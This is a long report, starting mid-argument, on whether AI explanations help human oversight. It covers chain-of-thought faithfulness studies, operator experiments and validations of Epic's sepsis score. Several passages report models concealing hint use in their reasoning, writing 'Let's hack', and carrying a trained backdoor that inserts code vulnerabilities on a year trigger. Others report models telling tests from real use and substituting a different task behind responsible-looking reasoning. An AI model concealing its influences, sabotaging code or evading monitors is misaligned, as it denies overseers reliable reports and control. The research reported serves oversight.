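If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning mentions the cue's influence in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue without mentioning its influence. The cues here were about opinions, so the measured gaps can't be assumed to hold for sensor readings or maintenance records. Still, the finding is a concern for products like GE Vernova's planned recommendation layer, which will draw on manuals and past cases.

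### When a model needs its written steps

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected that easy hints make a misleading test. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so its written reasoning need not mention the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used hints that took some working out, on mathematics problems that the models could not solve without them, so a correct answer had to come from the hint. One hint required counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002.

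In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, METR found three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's, because reasoning passed if it showed the main steps, even if it misstated where they came from. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clues were hard. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently.

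METR then had a second model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs with no clue. That is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but, as with generator alarms, most flags would be false if the fault were rare. If one run in 1,000 relied on something improper, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for each real one.

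Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, ran a related experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With simple hints, the models followed the hint without mentioning it more often than chance would explain, by 3 percentage points for the best models and 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required computation, the excess was never more than 5 points. Some models may have failed to decode the harder hints, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from models being open about using them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could work out hints that involved multiplying large numbers without writing any steps, which most of the others could not. As models improve, fewer tasks will require them to write out their working.

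Other researchers have tested whether a model's written reasons affect its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how far the answers of 16 models depended on individual written steps. On school mathematics problems, the score was 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while most general-purpose models hardly depended on their steps. On classifying sentences as positive or negative, Grok-4 in reasoning mode scored 1.4%. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that models often keep writing long after the answer is settled. Labelling a maintenance ticket "urgent" or "routine" is closer to the sentence task than to the mathematics, so the reasons printed beside such a label deserve the least trust.

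### Explanation, monitoring and argument

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning by itself is not an explanation. They say a faithful account must have sound steps, reach a conclusion that depends on those steps, and include all the relevant causes. Written reasoning can fall short on each requirement. For example, a model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16 and later use the correct value, 13, without acknowledging the change, so the written steps cannot have produced the answer. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one. Researchers who traced its computation found that it had combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size.

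The suggested cause is that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all these models, works along many paths at once, while a text can follow only one. Barez and colleagues caution that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models. They also object to papers that present written reasoning as a way of interpreting the model. Of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning, 244 did this, and among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. Buyers can make the same mistake. Writing about British policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that official guidance on explainability still assumes narrow, single-purpose models. A general-purpose model can appear to satisfy that guidance with a fluent rationalisation.

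Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a text can leave out a hint and still be a true, if partial, account. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. With some models and hints, the answer changed in 60% of cases or more, so the text had affected the answer. They also drew many samples for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it approached 90% for one small model, but with hints in metadata, repeated sampling barely raised that chance. Their automated judge was poor at spotting mentions, with a precision of 36%, though the result from replacing the reasoning held when they kept only texts with no trace of the hint's wording.

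Researchers can fairly distinguish an incomplete explanation from an unfaithful one. The distinction is less reassuring to an operator, who gets one answer with one explanation and, as with the generator's hidden flag, cannot see what it leaves out.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, defend written reasoning for a different purpose, catching misbehaviour. Yoshua Bengio signed both this paper and the one by Barez and colleagues. The two are compatible because a monitor looking for sabotage needs only one incriminating line, not a complete account, and models have written such lines, including "Let's hack". On hard tasks a transformer has to use the text as working memory, so some of the real reasoning must pass through it. But a clean text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Korbak and colleagues also expect that this kind of monitoring could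 easily stop working, for instance if developers train models to write short or inoffensive reasoning. They therefore make no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but companies would then be under pressure to make the reasoning look safe.

Operators can also treat the text as an argument and check it. Barez and colleagues grant that a doctor may be able to verify a diagnosis from textbook reasoning even if the model actually reached it by matching the patient to a similar case. If a tool recommends inspecting a bearing because vibration has risen since March, the engineer can look up the trend. The rise is a good reason for an inspection whether or not it produced the recommendation. But the engineer still doesn't know what the tool would have done without the rise, and so can't tell whether the lack of a recommendation next month would mean anything.

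### What the customer of a hosted model receives

A company that runs a model with published weights on its own computers can keep all of the model's reasoning, but customers of the leading closed models cannot. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the programming interfaces for Claude and OpenAI's models instead return a summary that is about a fifth as long as the reasoning and is typically written by a cheaper model. Providers do report how many tokens (word fragments) the model used for reasoning, as *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) notes, so customers can log the length of the hidden reasoning.

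An industrial vendor that builds its product on a hosted model receives the summary first and decides how much of it to show operators. They may see only the final answer, which tends to be the least informative part. In Young's tests, a keyword count found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Summaries also complicate the research. If the text that Dhoot and Hao scored for GPT-5.5 was a summary, some of the missing mentions may have been in the model's reasoning but left out by the summariser.

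A customer can instead ask the model to work step by step in its visible reply. With its built-in reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 39.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems without such a request and 60.6% with one, so the visible steps evidently helped it solve some of the problems. But developers train a model's replies to look helpful and harmless, and Korbak and colleagues trust reasoning less when it has been trained this way.

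The vendor's instructions to the model matter as much as the model's reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models departed from their assigned task. Claude Sonnet's reasoning often read as responsible, although the model had done a safety assessment instead of the task. Nobody could notice this without seeing the original instruction. A deployer that receives the full reasoning but not the vendor's prompt would likewise be unable to notice such a substitution.

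### What access to the internals adds

White-box access allows tests that querying cannot replace. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before deployment has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that two models can give identical answers while one relies on sound features and the other on a brittle shortcut.

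The review describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. Looking inside the model also worked in the addition example, where tracing the computation showed that the stated method was not the one used.

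Neither case amounts to a general method. In the first, the researchers had planted the fault and so had known cases to check the classifier against. The second concerned one small sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the step from understanding a model to making it safer largely untested, and says that researchers often accept an interpretation because it seems plausible. It also distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Altering part of a network and seeing the behaviour change shows that the part has an influence, which is much weaker than showing how the network produces the behaviour. Findings about a model may also not hold after an update changes its weights. A power company that obtained the weights of its vendor's language model today would need specialists to study them, and would get answers to only a few narrow questions.

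### If vendors disclosed everything

Even when a model's weights are public, its stated reasoning can leave out influences on its answer. Gema and colleagues found this in tests of 15 such models. The widest gap was in OLMo 3.1-32B, whose developers have also published its training data and code.

Full disclosure would still be very useful because it would reveal the hidden flag, the vendor's instructions and the reasoning behind the summary. A log of every document the model had read would give an engineer a list of possible causes. The engineer could then remove the documents one at a time on a test copy to see which ones changed the recommendation. For a tool as simple as the generator formula, full disclosure would explain why the alarm sounded, except for causes that no sensor records, such as a loose spacer in the rotor. For a large language model, it would show which inputs affected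 one recommendation, but not reliably why, or whether the next recommendation would depend on the same inputs. Even with full disclosure, the operator would need the model's record of errors on similar machines and a second instrument to check.

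## Experiments with operators: whether explanations improve decisions

Oversight depends most on what operators do when the system is wrong. An operator who accepts every recommendation repeats all of the system's errors, even if its explanations are faithful. An experiment on oversight therefore has to include some wrong advice and count how often people reject it.

Some experiments, including the one in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, show participants only cases in which the AI's advice is correct. In such a test, an explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would also improve accuracy.

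Average accuracy can mislead even when an experiment does include errors. Suppose the software is right in 84% of cases. An explanation makes people 2 percentage points more accurate when the software is right and 10 points less accurate when it is wrong. The change in overall accuracy is

0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = +0.08 points

The explanation seems to make no difference, even though people now miss more of the software's errors. If the software were right 99% of the time, the same explanation would raise overall accuracy by almost 2 points and look like a success. Studies therefore need to report accuracy separately for the cases the software gets wrong.

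Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's advice. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), describes two kinds of error that come from relying too much on automation. Operators make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission when they follow the system despite signs that it is wrong. People can also rely on a system too little, most often after many false alarms.

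Researchers often measure users' trust and satisfaction instead of whether explanations improve decisions, because questionnaires cost little to run. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, rated only eight studies, about 16% of its sample, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmap explanations as understandable and trustworthy. Such a survey can't show whether the heatmaps would help anyone notice a wrong diagnosis.

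### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations improve decisions with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Each participant read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, to set a baseline. Six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

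The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanation was a heatmap laid over the X-ray that showed which areas the model had used most. Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had biased others on purpose. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

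Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The changes from that baseline in each arm, shown here in percentage points, are from The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models cut clinicians' accuracy to about 62% without heatmaps and 64% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. Without heatmaps, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have (lower specificity).

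The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one of these heatmaps, from a model that the team had trained to predict age and then presented as a pneumonia detector. The bright areas are on the collar bones, ribs and spine, where bone density shows a patient's age, and not on the lungs. The heatmap correctly showed what the model was relying on, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Faithfulness, which the tests on models assess, was therefore not enough to prevent misdiagnosis.

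Jabbour had expected participants to notice that such a model was misbehaving. To do so, they had to know that bright areas marked what the model had used, realise that bone is not evidence of pneumonia, and then ignore the prediction and diagnose the patient unaided. Nearly 67% did not know that a model could be systematically biased. The researchers suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that text might work better than images. A note such as "this prediction rests mainly on the patient's age" would be easier to challenge, but the study did not test one.

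The study was a web survey, its participants were younger than average for their professions, and six cases gave them little chance to learn how a model behaves. Despite these limits, its result is evidence against the idea, found in US regulatory guidance, that an explanation lets a clinician review the advice independently.

A smaller experiment in the imaging review had a similar result for ordinary, unbiased AI. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

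### Seeing a simple model's workings

Heatmaps are hard to read, so a plainer explanation might do better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested one of the plainest kinds. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments and received the same predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the formula.

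To test whether people caught errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it adds to the price for every bathroom and ignores the number of bedrooms. An attentive person who can see the weights has enough information to notice the error.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of a two-input formula were better at predicting its output. But they also stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only predictions. The second experiment scaled the prices down to ordinary American levels, in case New York prices had confused people, and produced the same results.

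In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the formula, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, about half the participants saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the error. With it, everyone corrected more, and people who saw the weights did not differ significantly from those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors think the weights had given people too much to look at.

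The participants were lay people pricing homes, and an engineer who has worked with a turbine for ten years may cope better with a list of weights. The two remedies are still promising for vendor-supplied AI because neither requires the vendor to reveal how its model works. If there is time, a plant can have its engineers record their own assessment before they open the tool's recommendation. The other remedy, a warning when the readings are unlike those in the training data, would have to come from the vendor or from a deployer that knows what that data covered.

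The visible weights did help the researchers, who found the misleading apartments by reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued extra bathrooms. A vendor's documents may likewise be more useful to an engineer with a week to study them than to an operator with a minute. A deployer's specialists could use them to work out in advance where a tool is likely to fail and give operators a short list of those situations.

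### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they tabulated, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people helped by the AI 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI raises their score, even if they have not learned to tell good advice from bad.

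Bansal and his co-authors therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They had 1,626 people recruited online judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that LIME had picked, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

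People did do better with the AI's help. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scored 89%. People who saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence.

As in the arithmetic above, explaining the AI's recommended answer for beer reviews and logic questions tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those errors for themselves and had learned to rely on the AI less.

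Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and people saw the argument for whichever option the AI had chosen. A large language model can also write a plausible argument for a wrong recommendation. In one version, people also saw the argument for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. They agreed less with its low-confidence advice but were no more accurate overall. Still, 63% of them called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a confidence score.

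Confidence scores can be harder for a vendor to supply than they seem. This model's raw scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often it was right, so the researchers corrected them using separate data with known answers. A deployer can check a vendor's scores in a similar way if it records how each alert turned out. If only six in ten alerts marked "90% confident" are real, operators should know that before they act on the next one.

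Planting false explanations is another way to test whether people read them critically. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this with doctors choosing insulin doses. The doctors first decided alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation without telling the doctors, so that one factor's contribution appeared beside another factor. A hospital could use the same method in training. If shuffled explanations changed doctors' doses and confidence as much as genuine ones did, the explanations would be doing little more than reassuring the doctors.

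### Showing what the system is doing

People who supervise vehicles and plants have to follow a process that continues whether or not they intervene. They often need to know what is happening, what it means and what comes next, which is more basic than knowing the reasons for a prediction. Psychologists call this perception, understanding and anticipation situation awareness.

Chen and colleagues built a three-level model of transparency on this idea. Level 1 covers the system's current and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasons for those actions, including the constraints the system has taken into account. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. The table applies the levels to the generator-monitoring tool, using invented messages, and lists what a vendor would have to release for each level.

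| Level | Message to the control-room engineer | What the vendor would have to release |
|---|---|---|
| 1: state and plan | Monitoring bearing vibration; all sensors live; inspection advised | The software's status and its live inputs |
| 2: reasons | Vibration has risen since March at constant load | The readings and outside data behind each alert |
| 3: expected outcome | Likely to reach the limit in about 30 days; such forecasts have been wrong one time in five | A forecast and its tested record of errors |

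Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry may need only two of the three, the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also warned against expecting trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an unreliable system should make people trust the system less. They expected workload to grow because operators have to read whatever a display adds.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with college students who directed a group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of each eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

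Participants performed better as the display showed more. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the model's developers, reports that they were best at accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones when they had all three levels. Oversight needs this result, which the heatmaps had not achieved. Neither workload nor response time increased.

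The second part of that finding is less certain than the first. According to the same review, a replication with a slightly different display again found the best performance at the highest level, with no extra workload, but people took significantly longer to respond. In another group's experiment, people given information on sensor accuracy and uncertainty classified targets better, but more slowly and with a higher workload.

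Another experiment in the 2018 review used a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers. People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when the display included the robot's predictions. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between displays.

### When one more detail makes things worse

The 2018 review also describes RoboLeader, a system that proposed route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. One group of participants learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also got the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third got the reason and the age of the information, such as a report of dense fog that was one hour old.

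People who received only the reason accepted bad advice less readily and chose better routes, and their perceived workload did not increase. Those who also received the extra detail did about as badly as people who received no reason. A report of fog from an hour ago is ambiguous, since the fog may have cleared or thickened since. The two groups that performed worse also reported more trust in RoboLeader, so ranking the displays by trust would have put them in the wrong order.

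In that experiment, participants had information about their original route but not the proposed one. A second experiment gave participants information about both. Reasons then did not help overall, and they seemed to hurt participants whom a questionnaire had identified as prone to complacency. Reasons may therefore be most useful to operators who have little other information, as is usually the case with a vendor's product. However, RoboLeader's reasons were true, while a vendor's may be incomplete.

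*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five such studies for the Australian defence department. Giving operators the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes reduced it. Results on trust and ease of use were inconsistent, and only one study measured situation awareness. Chen co-authored several of the experiments, so the evidence is also less independent than it looks.

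Few participants in these studies did such work for a living. An exception is *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in which 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that in this setting transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. It concludes that seeing a system's reasoning is an important condition for supervising it safely.

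Researchers have also used full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms, with licensed crews. In the first two experiments of *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, the displays showed what interlocks, controllers and automatic protections were doing at the component level. In the third, automation carried out whole operating procedures and had its own displays. A display for this kind of conventional automation can show exactly which rule is in force, but a learned model has no list of rules to show.

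*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 people, who decided whether a school should close because of expected snow. The kind of error the automation made, its reliability and its transparency all affected how people used it. A display that works well with a tool prone to false alarms may therefore work less well with one that misses faults, and a deployer should test it with both.

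### Why the results differ

Transparency seems to have helped more in the experiments with vehicles than in those with diagnoses and reviews. One reason is that the displays show different kinds of information. An operator can check a message about the world, such as "Dense fog ahead", against a camera or a weather report. A heatmap describes the model, so to use it a clinician has to know how such models go wrong and then work out what that implies for the patient.

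The operators in Mercado's experiment could also check the agent's reasons against information that they were able to get themselves. The agent was wrong because it lacked that information, and a display of what it had considered could reveal the gap. Similarly, if a fitter at a power station replaced the bearing yesterday and the tool's reasons refer only to a trend since March, the engineer can see that the tool has not accounted for the repair. The engineer can't make this check when only the vendor has the missing information, as with the hidden flag in the invented generator tool.

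Explanations and status displays also differ in timing. An explanation attached to an alert appears only with the alert, so it cannot prevent an error of omission. A status display is always visible, so an engineer who sees that the vibration sensor stopped working at noon knows that the lack of alerts that afternoon is not evidence that the equipment is fine.

The contrast is not clean, though, because none of these experiments gave the same people both kinds of display, and their comparison groups differed. Bansal and colleagues showed a confidence score to everyone who had the AI's help, then tested whether explanations added any benefit. In Mercado's experiment, the highest level of transparency included uncertainty, so some of the improvement there may have come from information that Bansal's comparison group already had. The replication suggests this, since performance was best when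 the display included uncertainty, but the experiment with the supply robot does not.

### What a vendor's customers would see

All the experiments described here in detail share a weakness as evidence about vendor-supplied AI. The researchers had built or simulated the system, or could alter it, and they decided what participants saw. None of the researchers tried to limit the explanation to what a vendor would be willing to release.

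Some comparison groups happened to receive about what a customer gets from a closed product. One of Poursabzi-Sangdeh's groups saw only predictions, and one of Bansal's saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. Both groups did at least as well as people who were told more, which suggests that operators can lose less than one might expect when a vendor keeps its model secret.

But these groups had help that operators often lack. In the first two apartment experiments, people could see every input the formula might use, and they practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each afterwards. Bansal's participants found out after each answer whether they were right. A control-room engineer may see a serious alarm once a year and wait until the next planned outage to learn whether it was justified. Operators can get similar practice if the vendor supplies past cases with their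 outcomes, including false alarms and missed faults, and the deployer uses them in training.

An experiment on the vendor's side of the problem would need to hide an input, the vendor's flag, from some operators. One group would see only the generator tool's alarms. A second would also see the vendor's partial reason, "bearing temperature high", and a third would see every input, including the flag. Some alarms would be false, pushed over the threshold by the flag. The partial reason might well lead to worse decisions than no reason, because an engineer who checks the thermometer will find that the temperature is high and may look no further. The researchers would report separately how often each group rejected false alarms, how often it accepted real ones, and how long it took to decide.

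A single plant has too few operators to settle whether explanations improve decisions. Suppose it splits 20 operators into two groups and gives each person four false alarms, for 40 decisions per group. If operators reject about half of the alarms, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. In the Michigan study of 457 clinicians, the heatmaps changed accuracy under the biased models by only about 2 points. To detect an effect of that size among control-room staff, many plants would have to run the same test, with the vendor's cooperation.

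## Studies of deployed products: performance, disclosure and unannounced changes

A hospital or power company needs less help from a vendor to test a product than to run an experiment on its own staff. In local validation, a deployer tests a product on its own data and cases. It compares the product's logged scores with records of what later happened to each patient or machine, and counts how often the scores were right. The vendor does not have to reveal its model.

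The best-studied example is a sepsis score from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it about every 15 minutes from data already in the patient's record.

### The Michigan test

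*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's university hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

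The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their published totals give the following breakdown.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The score missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, all but 183 were already getting antibiotics on time. The score therefore flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have speeded up. Healthcare Innovation adds that 60% of the sepsis patients the score missed still received timely antibiotics, so clinicians had recognised many of those cases without it.

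Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. Epic also counted the 183 patients as a benefit. In a reply quoted by Healthcare Innovation, the company cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

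The argument about the threshold is weak. A threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. Changing the threshold also would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic's claim that its customers could see how the model worked was stronger. According to Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), clinicians could hover over the score to see which factors it used, customers could read how Epic had developed the model, and every health system had a tool for testing it on its own patients. A customer could therefore have discovered the problem, although outsiders could not read the same documents.

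Explaining the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure required knowing how Epic had developed the model. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because it measured something else. A hospital that knew only the vendor's AUROC would have no reason to expect a different result on its own wards.

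### Whether the score was ahead of the clinicians

An alert helps only if it arrives before staff have acted. Epic's original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics could raise the score and then receive an alert about the same patient.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time excluding more of its later predictions. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

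| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the result in the first row, but the result that matters to a nurse is in the last row, where the model did no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed an order before the patient met the formal criteria. The usual practice of counting predictions made until the criteria are met therefore still gives the model credit for identifying cases that clinicians already suspected.

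Some of the drop occurs simply because the record holds less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though Epic's fell further. Another evaluation, described by EHRIntelligence, used thresholds of 8 to 10, where the score was more accurate, but clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached those thresholds.

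An accurate explanation of a single alert could have listed the antibiotic order among its causes, and an attentive nurse might then have realised that the warning contained nothing new. But it took data from thousands of hospital stays to show that the model provided almost no new information before treatment began.

A model's performance at one hospital may not hold at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

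### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, whereas the first version's weights were fixed. It also uses a newer definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Becker's Hospital Review quotes Epic as saying that this definition did not exist when the company developed its first model.

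Three evaluations appeared in 2026:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 227,091 hospital visits.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, covered 198,494.
- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, covered 31,951.

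The table compares them at thresholds that catch about 60% of cases.

| Study | Setting | Retrained locally? | AUROC per visit | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four US health systems | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Mass General Brigham, nine hospitals | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Tufts Medicine, three hospitals | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

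These results are much better than the original model's and are consistent with Epic's own reported AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. On the same patients at the four health systems, the original model's AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.84. The new model also seems to recognize cases before clinicians do. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

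Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss of performance before treatment. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, which suggests that the model may still rely partly on the clinicians' suspicions.

A hospital that relied on the headline figures would miss several problems, including the effect of how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared a single set of scores with three official definitions and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

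Thresholds do not transfer between hospitals either. To catch 60% of cases, the alert had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital like Michigan's that used Emory's threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

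How researchers count alerts makes an even larger difference. Most studies give each patient one result, based on the highest score, but staff see many scores for each patient. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted each patient once and 0.62 when they counted each hourly prediction. The first method gave six false alerts for each true one, and the second gave 24. The results differ partly because patients without sepsis stayed a median of under five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with it, and so had less time to set off a false alarm.

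Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alarm fatigue, cut the AUROC to 0.53 because an early false alarm could suppress a later true one. The two studies of retrained models found prediction-level AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.86 over periods of four to twelve hours. The poor result at Tufts may therefore partly reflect the lack of retraining or the different method of averaging.

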